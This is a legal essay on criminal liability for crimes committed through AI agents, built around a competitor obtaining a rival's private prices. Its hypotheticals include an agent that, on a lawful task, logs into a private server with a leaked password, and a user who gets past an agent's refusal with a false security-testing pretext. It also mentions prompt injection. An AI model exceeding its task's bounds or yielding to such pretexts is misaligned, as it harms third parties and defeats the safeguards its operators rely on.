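# Criminal responsibility for harm a person causes through an AI agent

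## What does it mean to commit a crime through someone or something else?

When a person sets an AI agent to work and a crime results, a court has to decide whether that person is guilty, and of what. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking steps itself, such as running code, browsing or sending messages. A person can therefore ask for a result and leave the agent to choose the method, which may be unlawful. Criminal courts have dealt for centuries with people who commit crimes through other people. Someone who kills by having an unwitting child deliver a poisoned drink is guilty of murder, and a leader who passes an order to kill down a chain of command may be too. The doctrines behind those results vary between countries, but their basic elements are much the same in England, the United States and the international courts that try war crimes and genocide.

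### Conduct and mental state

A crime normally requires both forbidden conduct (the *actus reus*) and a blameworthy mental state (the *mens rea*). Wishing for a rival's ruin is not a crime, and a driver who causes a crash during an unforeseeable seizure has usually not committed one either. Under the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), a template for US state legislatures, a person can be guilty only if they acted voluntarily or failed to do something they were physically able to do. A failure to act counts only if the law imposes a duty to act.

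The Code's four mental states are a convenient scale, and most legal systems have something close to them. A person acts with intent (the Code's word is "purposely") when their conscious object is to do the forbidden thing or bring about the forbidden result. A person acts with knowledge when they are aware that their conduct is of the forbidden kind, or practically certain that it will cause the result. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Negligence means failing to notice such a risk when a reasonable person would have noticed it, if that failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. For example, a builder who drops a beam off a roof and hits a man below acts with intent if he was aiming at the man, and with knowledge if he only wanted to be rid of the beam but was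 certain it would hit him. He is reckless if he knew that people often walk there and dropped it anyway, and negligent if he never thought to look.

The mental state the prosecution must prove depends on the offence. Where a statute names none, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, most ordinary American criminal statutes require the accused to have known the facts that made the conduct criminal, but not to have known that it was unlawful. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a conviction requires both intent and knowledge unless another provision applies. "Intent" there is wider than in the Code, since it also covers a person who is aware that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. Some offences, many of them minor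 or regulatory, require no mental state for some or all of their elements, which lawyers call strict liability.

### Perpetrators and accessories

Several people can be guilty of one crime in different roles. The perpetrator (many legal texts say "principal") is the person who carries out the forbidden conduct, or causes it, with the required mental state. An accessory encourages or helps. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, gives the example of a burglary in which one person enters the building and steals while another drives the car or keeps watch, knowing what is happening inside. Both are guilty of burglary, even if the second person's help made no difference to the outcome. Under an 1861 Act, a court can punish an accessory as it would a perpetrator.

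The distinction matters, even though the conviction and maximum sentence are the same, because an accessory's guilt is derivative, meaning that it depends on a crime somebody else commits. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gave an example in its 2007 report *Participating in Crime*. A man sells a crowbar to a burglar, knowing what it is for, and the police arrest the burglar before he can use it. At common law the seller was guilty of nothing, because there was no burglary for him to be an accessory to. Parliament has since made assisting or encouraging a crime an offence in its own right, but a person still becomes an accessory to burglary only if somebody commits or attempts the burglary.

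American courts once followed an even stricter common-law rule, under which they could not convict an accessory until they had convicted the perpetrator, according to the treatise chapter *Liability of the Secondary Party in Relation to the Primary Party*. Nearly all states have dropped that rule. Capps (2024) reports in *Rethinking Accomplice Liability* that many have gone further and now judge accessories by their own mental state and defences. No American jurisdiction, however, judges them by their own conduct alone. Capps thinks they all should, arguing that people are morally responsible only for what they themselves do. A court should therefore ask what crime the accessory's own act and mental state amount to, without considering the other person's crime.

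The Law Commission proposed something similar in 1993, when it wanted to replace accessory liability with separate offences of assisting and encouraging crime. It later changed its mind, partly because "assisting murder" seemed too mild a label for somebody who instigates a killing. It also wanted courts to remain able to convict both of two burglars when nobody can prove which of them went in and which kept watch, as the existing rules allow. These are reasonable grounds for keeping derivative liability among humans, but keeping it means that accessory liability still depends on another person's crime.

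Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, points out that assistance must result in a crime. A fully autonomous system that carries out all of the conduct commits no crime, because it is not a legal person and cannot form a mental state, so a person who helps it is not an accessory. A person can still be an accessory if another human uses the software to commit a crime. Coco gives the example of an intelligence officer who oversees the development of a profiling system that a government later uses to round up an ethnic or religious minority. The officer may be an accessory to the officials' crime. If no other human is guilty of the crime, a prosecutor who wants a conviction for the completed offence will usually have to show that the person who used the AI agent was a perpetrator.

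### Perpetration through another

The same gap arises when only humans are involved. Suppose a man hands a courier a parcel containing a bomb and says it is a birthday present. The bomb kills the recipient. The courier did not know about the bomb and has not committed murder, so the sender cannot be an accessory to the courier's crime. The common law instead treats the sender as the perpetrator of the murder and the courier as an innocent agent, a person through whom someone else commits a crime and who is not guilty of it. The parcel example comes from the Law Commission.

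Innocent agency is part of a wider concept called perpetration through another, or indirect perpetration, which has three classic forms. In the first, the person who carries out the act is mistaken about the facts, like the courier. In the second, that person is incapable of guilt or acts under coercion, such as a small child, someone whose mental illness destroys the capacity to understand or control their conduct, or someone threatened with a gun. In the third, the person behind the crime controls an organisation whose members carry out orders almost automatically. The leader is then a perpetrator even if the subordinates are fully guilty themselves. German lawyers call this third form *Organisationsherrschaft*, control over an organisation, and its conditions are demanding. As Coco notes, judges of the International Criminal Court first explored it in 2008, in the case against the Congolese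 militia leader Germain Katanga.

The boundaries of these forms differ between legal systems. The Law Commission's draft bill of 2007 treated children under ten, the insane and people acting without the required fault as innocent agents. If the person who carried out the act had a complete defence such as duress, the bill would instead have made the person behind them guilty as an accessory, an exception to the rule that an accessory can be guilty only if someone else commits a crime. In the German and international tradition, a person who coerces another with threats can be a perpetrator.

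Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute covers anyone who commits a crime alone, together with others, or "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Someone who commits a crime through another person can therefore be responsible whether that person is guilty, like a subordinate who carries out a leader's crime, or innocent, like a courier who unknowingly delivers a bomb. The article is awkward to apply to software because scholars dispute whether an AI agent can be "another person" or is simply a tool, like a gun.

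### The AI agent and the people around it

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, distinguishes AI agents from earlier AI systems with the example of a trip from Paris to London. An earlier system would name the best train, whereas an AI agent books the ticket. The agent's conduct depends on instructions from more than one source. The user gives the agent its task. The operator configures and runs it, and so decides, for example, which accounts and tools it can reach. The developer built the underlying model and trained limits into it. Krook describes the result as a nested set of instructions. A user may ask for a holiday booking while the agent also follows a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the user did not write.

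One person or company can fill more than one of these roles. Somebody who installs an AI agent on a home computer and gives it errands is both operator and user, and a company that builds a model and sells it as a finished assistant is both developer and operator. The role names describe who did what, but they don't determine guilt, which depends on each person's conduct and mental state.

The prevailing view is that an AI agent cannot itself be guilty. Krook argues that it is not a legal person, cannot "act" in the legal sense, and has no guilty mind. Legal texts support this view. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction only over natural persons, meaning human beings. The Model Penal Code defines an act as a bodily movement and a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. Coco adds that it would be pointless to punish something that can neither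 suffer the consequences nor feel guilt, and reports that most scholars want the human behind the machine to remain responsible. A minority argues that a sufficiently independent system might one day be held responsible for its own conduct. They argue this most strongly for harms that cannot be traced to any human's wrongdoing.

The argument from the wording of existing law is the strongest of these. The argument that AI systems have no mind is weaker than it seems, because corporations have no body or mind of their own either, and legislatures have made them punishable anyway. Legislatures could in principle do the same for AI systems. Until one does, courts can convict only people and companies.

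### The responsibility gap

Perhaps none of them qualifies. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the conditions of responsibility. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), a philosophical paper about machines that learn. Its premise is that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary product passes control to the owner along with the operating instructions. A man who burns down his house with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

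This division is hard to apply to learning machines because their rules of behaviour change while they are in use. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that records how hard each type of terrain was to cross, uses those records to choose its route and drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can argue that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered after landing. In another example, a toy robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. Matthias concludes that nobody in such cases had enough control over the machine to take on responsibility for what it did.

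Krook applies the argument to AI agents. Neither the developers nor the user who wrote the request can predict everything an AI agent will do. The agent may make a mistake, pursue something other than what the user meant, or follow hostile text that a third party has planted for it to read (prompt injection). In criminal law, it doesn't follow that nobody is responsible. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and a person can be well aware of a risk without foreseeing the particular event. Matthias leaves room for this, conceding that a manufacturer might still be to blame for selling a learning machine without proper warning of its dangers. The examples in the 2004 paper are also all accidents, including the vehicle in the hole and the injured child. In none of them does the person at the controls hope for the harm or feel content to let it happen.

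### The price-list example

Three versions of one story cover the range between an outright order and an accident. A company keeps its unpublished prices on a private server. A competitor wants them and has a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. Accessing a computer without permission is a crime in most countries. In England and Wales, the statute is the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

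In version A, the user tells the coding agent to break into the rival's server and take the unpublished prices. The agent does so, choosing the method itself.

In version B, the user demands the rival's prices by Friday and says it does not matter how the coding agent gets them. The user never mentions a break-in. The coding agent finds no lawful source, breaks into the server and delivers the list on time.

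In version C, the user asks the AI agent for the prices on the rival's public website. The task as given is lawful. Partway through, the agent reaches a login page. It finds a password that was leaked online, logs in and returns prices that the rival never meant to publish.

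## If a person orders an AI agent to commit a crime, is it an innocent agent or a tool?

In version A of the price-list example, the user tells a coding agent to break into a rival's server, and it does so. Few lawyers would doubt that the user has committed a crime, but they disagree about how. Some compare the AI agent to a courier who unknowingly delivers a bomb, and treat it as an innocent agent whose conduct the law attributes to the user. Others compare it to the bomb, and treat it as a tool with which the user personally committed the crime. Either way, the user is normally a perpetrator and faces the same maximum sentence. The choice can matter when the AI agent fails or refuses, and for offences that only certain people can commit or that require deceiving a human.

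### Innocent agency and its statutory forms

The classic English case is *R v Michael* (1840). Catherine Michael wanted her baby son dead. She gave his nurse a bottle of laudanum, a poisonous solution of opium, told her it was medicine and asked her to give him a teaspoonful every night. The nurse did not think he needed it. According to Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*, a summary for law students, she left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where another child found it and gave some to the baby, who died. Michael argued that the other child had caused the death, but the court held that Michael had caused it. LexPlug's *People v. Acosta*, which despite its title summarizes *R v Michael*, gives the rule that when someone sets events in motion in order to kill and an innocent agent causes the death, the law treats the agent's act as that person's own.

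Michael had never asked the other child to do anything and did not know that the child would find the bottle. Innocent agency at common law therefore requires very little control over the innocent agent. In an Australian example from Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, a smuggler who sends drugs by air imports them through the airline and is the perpetrator, even though a customer hardly commands an airline.

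The American Law Institute wrote the innocent-agent doctrine into section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code. A person who has the mental state the offence requires is legally accountable for conduct they cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in. An AI agent is not a person under the Code, so the provision does not cover it. In a state that has copied this wording, the prosecution would have to rely on the user's own conduct, which the same section also makes a basis for guilt.

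The US federal provision, 18 U.S.C. section 2(b), is looser because it does not require an innocent person as the intermediary. Anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a perpetrator if the act would be a federal offence when that person or another performed it directly. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) quotes the provision alongside its German and Turkish counterparts. The revisers who drafted it in 1948 explained that it covers someone who brings about an element of an offence through "an innocent agent or instrumentality". A federal prosecutor therefore has little need to decide whether an AI agent is an innocent agent or a tool.

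German law does require a choice. Section 25(1) of the Criminal Code punishes as a perpetrator anyone who commits an offence "themselves or through another". A person who uses a tool commits the offence themselves. Committing it through another has stricter conditions than innocent agency in England. *Übersicht*, a teaching outline by Kunovic, Schäfer and Wache from the University of Freiburg, describes the intermediary as a human tool. The person behind the offence must make a causal contribution and must control the intermediary through superior knowledge or will. Catherine Michael had that control over the nurse, whom she deceived, but hardly over a child who happened to find the bottle. The intermediary must also normally lack something that guilt requires, such as intent or the capacity for guilt.

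### The case for calling it an innocent agent

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) is the best-known proposal to apply this doctrine to AI. It contains three models of liability, the first of which is perpetration via another. (The second covers crimes that are a natural and probable consequence of someone's actions, and the third would make the AI system itself liable.) *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) summarizes the first model. A child, a person with a severe mental disability or an animal cannot form the mental state for a crime. If somebody instructs one of them to commit it, for example by ordering a dog to attack, the law holds the instructor liable. An AI program can take the place of the dog, and the perpetrator is then the programmer or user who instructed it.

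This approach is attractive because it needs no new legislation and doesn't assume that the AI system has a mind. It also gives the right answer in simple cases. One of Hallevy's examples, as Kızılırmak reports it, is a robot that somebody programs to burn down a factory at night when nobody is there. The programmer is guilty of arson, and it would be absurd to acquit them because a robot lit the fire.

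Some writers on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, also consider perpetration through another a suitable way to hold the responsible humans liable. Coco cites Jens David Ohlin, Marco Sassòli and Elliot Winter among them. In one of Coco's hypothetical cases, a general knows that a weapon has previously mistaken civilians for combatants but deploys it in a city anyway, and it destroys a school. Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute seems at first to fit this case, because it covers crimes committed through another person even if that person is not criminally responsible.

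Supporters of applying the innocent agency doctrine to AI disagree about which systems it covers. Kızılırmak reports that Hallevy and others limit it to systems with little autonomy. In Hallevy's sense, a system that decided to commit an offence based on its own accumulated experience would no longer be an innocent agent. Others argue that the doctrine presupposes an intermediary who could understand what is happening and act differently, so a person could commit a crime "through" an AI system only if it were far more humanlike than any that now exists.

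Both positions have problems. A system with little autonomy is so much like a gun that calling it an innocent agent adds nothing. Hallevy himself compares it to a screwdriver, whose "action" is really the action of the person holding it. A highly autonomous system is more like a person, but a human who understands an order and freely decides to carry it out is not an innocent agent. The doctrine was made for people who lack full responsibility in some particular way, and it is hard to find a comparable level of machine autonomy.

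### The case for calling it a tool

Coco rejects the innocent-agent label because an AI system is not, or not yet, a person. Perpetration through another covers the use of a person as an instrument. Coco argues that an AI system is literally an instrument, so the human behind it is a direct perpetrator. Coco's example is a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it will strike hospitals and refugee shelters, which Coco considers much the same as pulling a trigger. Sassòli would call it perpetration through another, and these facts give that label some support, though for a different reason. The enemy soldiers who deploy the system are humans who don't know what the specialist has done to it, so they could be innocent agents in the ordinary sense even if the weapon is only a tool.

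Kızılırmak reaches the same conclusion as Coco, chiefly for German law, because AI systems have no will that somebody could dominate, their conduct is not an "act" in criminal law, and they are not human. When a surgeon operates with an AI-driven machine, the surgeon is the only perpetrator of any offence that results. Kızılırmak also points out that a person who gets someone else to commit an offence does not become its perpetrator merely because the other person escapes punishment. If someone persuades a member of parliament to insult a third party in a speech, parliamentary immunity may protect the member, but the persuader is still only an instigator (someone who induces another to commit an offence, and so a kind of accessory). So the fact that an AI agent cannot be punished is not a sufficient reason to treat the user as having acted through it.

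Teichmann (2026) gives the most detailed argument in *„Mittelbare Täterschaft“ durch kompromittierte Systeme*, which covers perpetration through hijacked computers. Criminals often attack through botnets, networks of computers they have infected and can command remotely, for example to flood a website with so much traffic that it stops working. Teichmann argues that the person who sends the command commits the offence themselves and that the infected machines are tools. Distance makes no difference, since direct perpetrators can also act from far away.

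Much of the argument is about the word "another" in section 25(1), which on the prevailing reading means a human being. If it included machines, almost any use of technology would be perpetration through another, and little would count as committing an offence oneself. Teichmann adds a constitutional objection. Article 103(2) of the German Basic Law allows punishment only if a statute defined the offence before the act, so courts may interpret a criminal statute but may not extend it by analogy to the detriment of the accused. Teichmann considers the step from humans to machines such an analogy. There is also a practical worry that under the wider reading a court might call a malware developer or the owner of a rented botnet an indirect perpetrator, when either may be an accessory or guilty only of a preparatory offence.

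The constitutional objection is sound as a reading of the text, but it would rarely lead to an acquittal. If a court cannot convict a user of committing the offence "through another", the user will usually be guilty of committing it "themselves". Coco concedes that the distinction also matters little under the Rome Statute, because the human is a perpetrator either way.

### An AI agent that plans and can refuse

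Botnets and scripts are easy cases. Teichmann describes a bot as something that carries out commands but decides nothing, and that cannot be mistaken or coerced. This description doesn't fit an AI agent very well. In version A, nobody tells the coding agent which weakness in the server to exploit. The agent might refuse the order because a break-in is unlawful. The user might then get around the refusal by falsely claiming to own the server and to be testing its security. A human security tester who believed the same lie and broke in would be a textbook example of an innocent agent.

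Teichmann anticipates part of this problem. Some attack routines already choose targets and routes or acquire wider access rights on their own. Teichmann thinks that describing a system as a person becomes less helpful as the system becomes more adaptive, and that courts should instead ask what the offender intended and whether the harm resulted from the danger the offender created or from an unusual course of events. This is good advice, but it doesn't show that an adaptive system decides nothing, so calling the system a tool needs a better defence.

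When the innocent agent is a human courier, the courier's mistake explains why the courier is not a murderer, and so why the law treats the sender as the perpetrator. An AI agent cannot be guilty whether or not it is mistaken, so the user's lie to it does not change who the perpetrator is. The prosecution can still use the lie as evidence, because a user who invents a security test to get past a refusal plainly knows that the access is unauthorised.

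The ability to refuse an order does not make an AI agent a person either. A guard dog may ignore the command to attack, and if it obeys, it chooses where to bite. Kızılırmak notes that German law does not count animals as "another", and nobody thinks an owner who sets a dog on a neighbour is innocent. Unlike a dog, an AI agent may refuse an order because it is illegal. But if a court therefore treated the agent as a human who had understood the order and carried it out, the agent would be the perpetrator and the user would be an instigator, outside the special case of control over an organisation. Since an AI agent cannot commit a crime, there would be no crime for the user to instigate. Treating the agent more like a person would thus make the user harder to convict. This seems to me the strongest reason to call an AI agent that follows an order a tool.

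In version A, the user still commits the offence "themselves", despite leaving so much to the AI agent. The user chose the victim and the crime, and the AI agent chose the method and the timing. A person who sends out a computer virus has no more control over the details than this user does. Teichmann holds that when malicious code runs by itself after its release, the lack of later control may limit what the offender intended but doesn't turn the offence into perpetration through another.

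The answer is less certain if the user did not choose the crime. A German court might then find that the user had not committed the offence "themselves", and the ban on analogy would prevent it from holding instead that they had committed it "through another". Teichmann's constitutional argument, which was prompted by botnets, would make a practical difference in such a case.

All this assumes that AI agents are not legal persons. Spilgies (2026), in *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, reviews a German thesis that proposes recognising sufficiently advanced AI as an "electronic person" with its own criminal responsibility. Spilgies notes that most German authors reject the idea. If a legislature adopted it, the meaning of "another" would again be unsettled, and a user who gives an unlawful order might be only an instigator.

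### When the label matters

Suppose a user orders an AI agent at nine in the morning to break into a server. The agent will study the server until eleven and then start trying passwords. If the police seize the user's computer at ten, has the user already attempted the crime?

Teichmann fears that the innocent-agent label would give the wrong answer about when an attempt begins. If the AI agent were an intermediary, it would be natural to say that the attempt began when the user released it. If it is a tool, the question is how close the offender's conduct has come to causing the harm. In a flooding attack, setting up the botnet is only preparation, and the attempt begins when the offender starts the flood against a particular target. With ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, having the program ready is also only preparation. The attempt begins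 when the encryption starts, or with a step that leads to it with nothing further in between.

This test is less clear for an AI agent than for a botnet. The user has nothing more to do after nine o'clock, which suggests there is already an attempt, but the AI agent still has a good deal to do, which suggests there is none until eleven. I think eleven is the better answer under Teichmann's test, because the rival's data is in no immediate danger while the AI agent is only studying the server. The tool label does not by itself produce that answer, since a time bomb raises the same difficulty without any intermediary. German law also lets an offender escape liability for an attempt by voluntarily preventing the crime. A user who stops the AI agent in time could rely on this whether the agent is labelled a tool or an innocent agent.

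American law handles the timing differently. Under the Model Penal Code, an attempt requires a substantial step towards the crime that strongly confirms the person's criminal purpose. The Code lists soliciting an innocent agent to carry out part of the offence as one possible step. If an AI agent counted as an innocent agent, the order at nine o'clock could be enough for an attempt. But the list is not exhaustive, so a court could treat the order as a substantial step without calling the AI an innocent agent.

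Whether an AI agent is called an innocent agent or a tool matters more if it refuses the order outright. Someone who asks another human to commit a crime may be guilty of soliciting or encouraging it even if the other person says no. Those offences generally require someone who could commit the crime, and an AI agent cannot. If the AI agent is treated as a tool, the prosecution could argue attempt instead. A man who aims at his enemy and pulls the trigger has attempted murder even if the gun jams, and giving an order to an AI agent that refuses might be an attempt for the same reason. The prosecution would still have to show that giving the order went beyond preparation.

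Some offences apply only to people with a certain status. In Germany, only a public official can commit the offence of making a false entry in a public register. An official who has an AI agent write the entry commits the offence directly. If the official used a clerk without that status, the prevailing opinion, according to Kunovic and colleagues, is that the official would also commit the offence, as a perpetrator through the clerk. An outsider who tricks the registry's AI agent into writing the false entry does not commit the official's offence, whether the agent is treated as a tool or an innocent agent, because neither the outsider nor the agent is an official. A separate offence covers people who cause false entries in public records, including electronic ones.

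In the United States, replacing a human official with an AI agent could change the result. Section 2(b) refers to acts that would be an offence if the accused "or another" performed them. In *United States v. Ruffin* (1979), a federal appeals court used it to uphold the conviction of a man who did not hold the required position but had caused an innocent official to misapply public money. If the outsider instead manipulates an AI agent that makes the payments, no official has acted. The prosecution could reply that the wording requires only that the payment would have been an offence if an official had made it. The defence would answer that somebody with the required position had in fact acted in *Ruffin*, and neither reading is obviously wrong.

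Offences of deception are the third area of difficulty. Ordinary fraud under German law requires a human being who is mistaken. If an AI agent sends lies to a pensioner and she transfers her savings, that condition is met, and the AI agent is a means of communication like a letter. No human is mistaken if the AI agent receives the lie, for instance when a company's purchasing system pays a forged invoice without any employee looking at it. Germany has a separate offence of computer fraud for manipulating data processing, and Teichmann treats it as another case of direct perpetration. The innocent-agent label would be awkward here, because a court that thought an AI agent could be mistaken as a courier can be would find it hard to explain why it could not also be a victim of ordinary fraud.

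English law largely avoids this problem. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system that responds without human intervention. The American wire fraud statute punishes the scheme to defraud, so the prosecution doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the lie.

Some cases involve a real innocent agent as well as a tool. Teichmann gives the example of an employee whom an attacker tricks into running a script that deletes the company's data. This is perpetration through another in the ordinary sense, because the employee is a human who acts by mistake. The same should hold if an AI agent wrote a deceptive email to the employee on the attacker's orders, because the attacker then uses the AI agent as a tool to deceive the employee and commits the offence through the employee. People may be innocent agents for the same reason if an AI agent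 hires them for a task without revealing the task's purpose.

### Version A in England, the United States and Germany

In England and Wales the user is guilty under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which carries a maximum sentence of two years. The offence is causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The user did this by setting the coding agent to work, so the prosecution does not need the doctrine of innocent agency. Since the Act requires only the intent to secure access, the offence is complete before the agent gets into the server. On a literal reading, the user would be guilty even if the agent refused, because processing the order is also a function of a computer, though a court might hesitate to go that far.

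The US federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and thereby obtain information. A prosecutor can argue that the user accessed the rival's server using the agent as a tool, or that the user willfully caused the access under section 2(b), and either argument should succeed. The maximum prison sentence for a first offence is usually one year, but it rises to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage, as a competitor seeking unpublished prices presumably did. Attempts are also punishable, so a user whose coding agent failed to get in could still be convicted if the order was a substantial step towards the offence.

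In Germany the charge would be data espionage under section 202a of the Criminal Code, which applies to anyone who overcomes a security measure to gain access to data not meant for them. The user commits the offence "themselves" and faces up to three years in prison. If the coding agent refuses or cannot get in, the result differs from that in England, because German law does not punish attempted data espionage. Section 202c covers some preparation, such as obtaining passwords or programs designed for data espionage, but a general-purpose coding agent is probably not such a program. The prosecution would do better to argue that the prices were a trade secret, because attempting to obtain one unlawfully for competitive purposes is an offence.

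## Does control of an organised hierarchy describe a person who commands many AI agents?

A user who can run one coding agent can usually run 500. Suppose the user in version A does so. One AI agent divides up the work, some look for weaknesses in the rival's server, others try passwords, and the user's software starts a new AI agent whenever one stops. This user is more like a general commanding troops than a burglar using a tool, and criminal law has a doctrine for people who command others in this way, called control over an organisation. Parts of the doctrine fit the 500 AI agents rather well, but it solves a problem that arises only when the subordinates are themselves guilty, and AI agents cannot be guilty.

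### Roxin's theory

An official who signs orders for mass killings may never touch a weapon. German law traditionally recognised perpetration through another only if the person who carried out the act was innocent. A guard who knowingly murders prisoners is not innocent, so the official was at most an accessory to the guard's crime. Many lawyers who dealt with Nazi crimes after 1945 thought this was backwards, because the official seemed more responsible than the guard.

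Czisnik's history of the theory, *Claus Roxins Aufsatz „Straftaten im Rahmen organisatorischer Machtapparate“ aus dem Jahr 1963* (2021), describes earlier attempts to solve the problem. In 1946 Gustav Radbruch, a law professor and former justice minister, wrote that anyone who abuses a right of command for criminal purposes is an indirect perpetrator, but he did not work out the conditions. At Nuremberg the American prosecutor Robert Jackson relied on conspiracy instead. He wanted the tribunal to declare whole organisations criminal, so that later courts could convict their members. This raised questions about who counted as a member and what each member had to know, most of which Jackson left to the later trials. The tribunal refused to treat Hitler's cabinet as a conspiracy, because there was no evidence that it had acted as a group after 1937. Czisnik points out that the lack of cabinet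 meetings was a sign of a system based on blind obedience to one man.

Claus Roxin, a German criminal lawyer, took a different approach in 1963 by asking who controlled the crime. *Separate opinion of Judge Howard Morrison on Mr Ntaganda's appeal* (Morrison, 2021) summarises his theory. A perpetrator is someone who dominates the criminal act, whether by carrying it out personally, sharing it with others or acting through another person. Roxin argued that a leader can dominate an act even though the subordinate who carries it out is fully responsible. The leader needs an organisation that operates outside the legal order and has a tight hierarchy and a ready supply of interchangeable members. If one guard refuses to shoot, another will take his place, so the leader can be certain that somebody will carry out the order.

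The idea was so controversial that the *Juristenzeitung*, a leading law journal, rejected Roxin's article. According to Czisnik, Roxin later recalled that he never had another article rejected.

### From the Berlin Wall to The Hague

German courts adopted the theory three decades later, in a case about killings at the border between East and West Germany. East German guards had shot people who tried to flee, and mines had killed others. The defendants were members of the National Defence Council, East Germany's top military body. The trial court had convicted them as instigators or helpers. On 26 July 1994, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 1994) held that they were indirect perpetrators of the killings, although the guards were themselves fully responsible.

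A later BGH judgment restates the rule that the person in the background can be an indirect perpetrator if they use an organisation's structure to set off a regular sequence of events that leads to the crime. They must know of these conditions, exploit the subordinate's unconditional readiness to commit the offence, and want the result as the product of their own action. The BGH lists states and military chains of command as typical settings, but also businesses and organisations run like businesses. This is wider than Roxin's theory, since an ordinary company does not operate outside the legal order.

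The theory reached international law through the case of Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui. Prosecutors alleged that the two men led the militias that attacked the Congolese village of Bogoro on 24 February 2003 and killed at least 200 civilians. To decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial, pre-trial judges at the International Criminal Court first had to say what committing a crime "through another person" means. Their *Decision on the confirmation of charges* (2008) adopted Roxin's theory for several reasons. Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute expressly covers the use of a person who is guilty, the crimes that come before the Court almost always involve many people, and courts in Germany, Argentina, Peru, Chile and Spain had dealt with the idea. Appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had rejected a related doctrine because it was not part of customary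 international law, but the pre-trial judges replied that their own Court must apply its Statute first.

They set out four things that the prosecution must show:

- The leader has control over the organisation, and this control shows in the subordinates' compliance with orders.
- The organisation is a hierarchy of superiors and subordinates.
- It has enough subordinates to guarantee that if one does not carry out an order, another will.
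- Compliance with the leader's orders is almost automatic.

A digest by the Case Matrix Network, *M.2. The perpetrator dominated over subordinates through an organized structure of power*, quotes the decision's description of each subordinate as "a mere gear in a giant machine". The phrase was a metaphor for people, but it now reads like a description of software.

A leader can also secure compliance by means other than replacing subordinates. Judges at the International Criminal Court gave the example of a militia that abducts children and uses severe punishments to train them to shoot, pillage, rape and kill. They considered the leader of such a militia a perpetrator because the subordinates comply automatically. A commander who orders a crime without this kind of control may be only an accessory under article 25(3)(b).

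### Why Katanga was not a perpetrator

The trial judges kept the theory but applied it strictly. The majority in the International Criminal Court's trial judgment (2014) explained that a leader does not need to coerce or deceive each subordinate, because the organisation functions whoever its members are. The organisation must not depend on its members' personal relationships. The judges quoted Roxin's example of half a dozen criminals who join forces and choose a leader. Such a group is not an apparatus of power, because only its members' ties to each other hold it together.

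The leader must also intentionally steer at least part of the organisation towards a crime, without leaving a subordinate free to decide whether the crime takes place. Finally, the leader must know his position in the organisation and the features that make its members comply.

The evidence against Katanga fell short of this. The militia had thousands of fighters, trained some of them and held parades. Katanga had the title of president. According to the International Criminal Court's summary of its judgment, he received weapons and ammunition and decided how much each commander got, and the commanders followed his instructions. He could also give other orders, but the judges could not establish what they were or whether anyone obeyed them. The prosecution also had not proved that he could punish the camp commanders. The judges therefore did not find that the militia was an organised apparatus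 of power or that Katanga controlled the crimes. The majority instead convicted him as an accessory, for contributing to the crimes of a group with a common purpose.

Katanga's title and his control of the ammunition were not enough to establish control without proof that he could get his orders carried out. This requirement is useful in cases involving AI agents, where several people may supply accounts, computing power or money without directing what the agents do.

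### The judges who rejected the theory

Some judges thought the International Criminal Court should never have adopted the theory of control over an organised hierarchy. When the Court acquitted Ngudjolo in 2012, Van den Wyngaert agreed with the acquittal but criticised the pre-trial judges' reading of the Statute (*Concurring Opinion of Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert*, 2012). Article 25(3)(a) refers to a crime committed through another *person*, and she saw no sign that the states that drafted it meant an organisation. Article 22(2) requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. She thought the same limits apply to the rules on who is responsible for a crime.

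She also objected to the theory's substance. She thought it dehumanised the relationship, because giving orders to an abstract organisation is different from influencing a human being. In her view, committing a crime through another person essentially means dominating that individual's will. Discipline within an organisation might help to prove that domination, but it is not a legal substitute for it.

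Morrison reached a similar conclusion in 2021, though he accepted that Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese militia leader, was rightly convicted. He argued that Roxin's theory makes sense in legal systems that offer few other ways to convict a leader, or that automatically give lower sentences to anyone who is not a perpetrator. The Rome Statute has neither feature, and it already holds people responsible for ordering crimes. The Defence for Germain Katanga (2009) had also argued that the existing forms of liability gave prosecutors enough options.

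The Court did not accept these objections. In 2021 it convicted Dominic Ongwen, a brigade commander in the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group that abducted children and made them fight. Some of the convictions were for attacks on camps for displaced people, which Ongwen committed through the fighters under his command. The Appeals Chamber upheld the convictions in 2022 and confirmed that article 25(3)(a) also covers several leaders who jointly commit a crime through their subordinates. The Ongwen judgments settled, in the Court's practice, that a leader can be a perpetrator through an organisation. Ongwen's subordinates were all human, so the judges had no reason to consider whether the organisation could consist of machines.

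### Control and hierarchy among 500 AI agents

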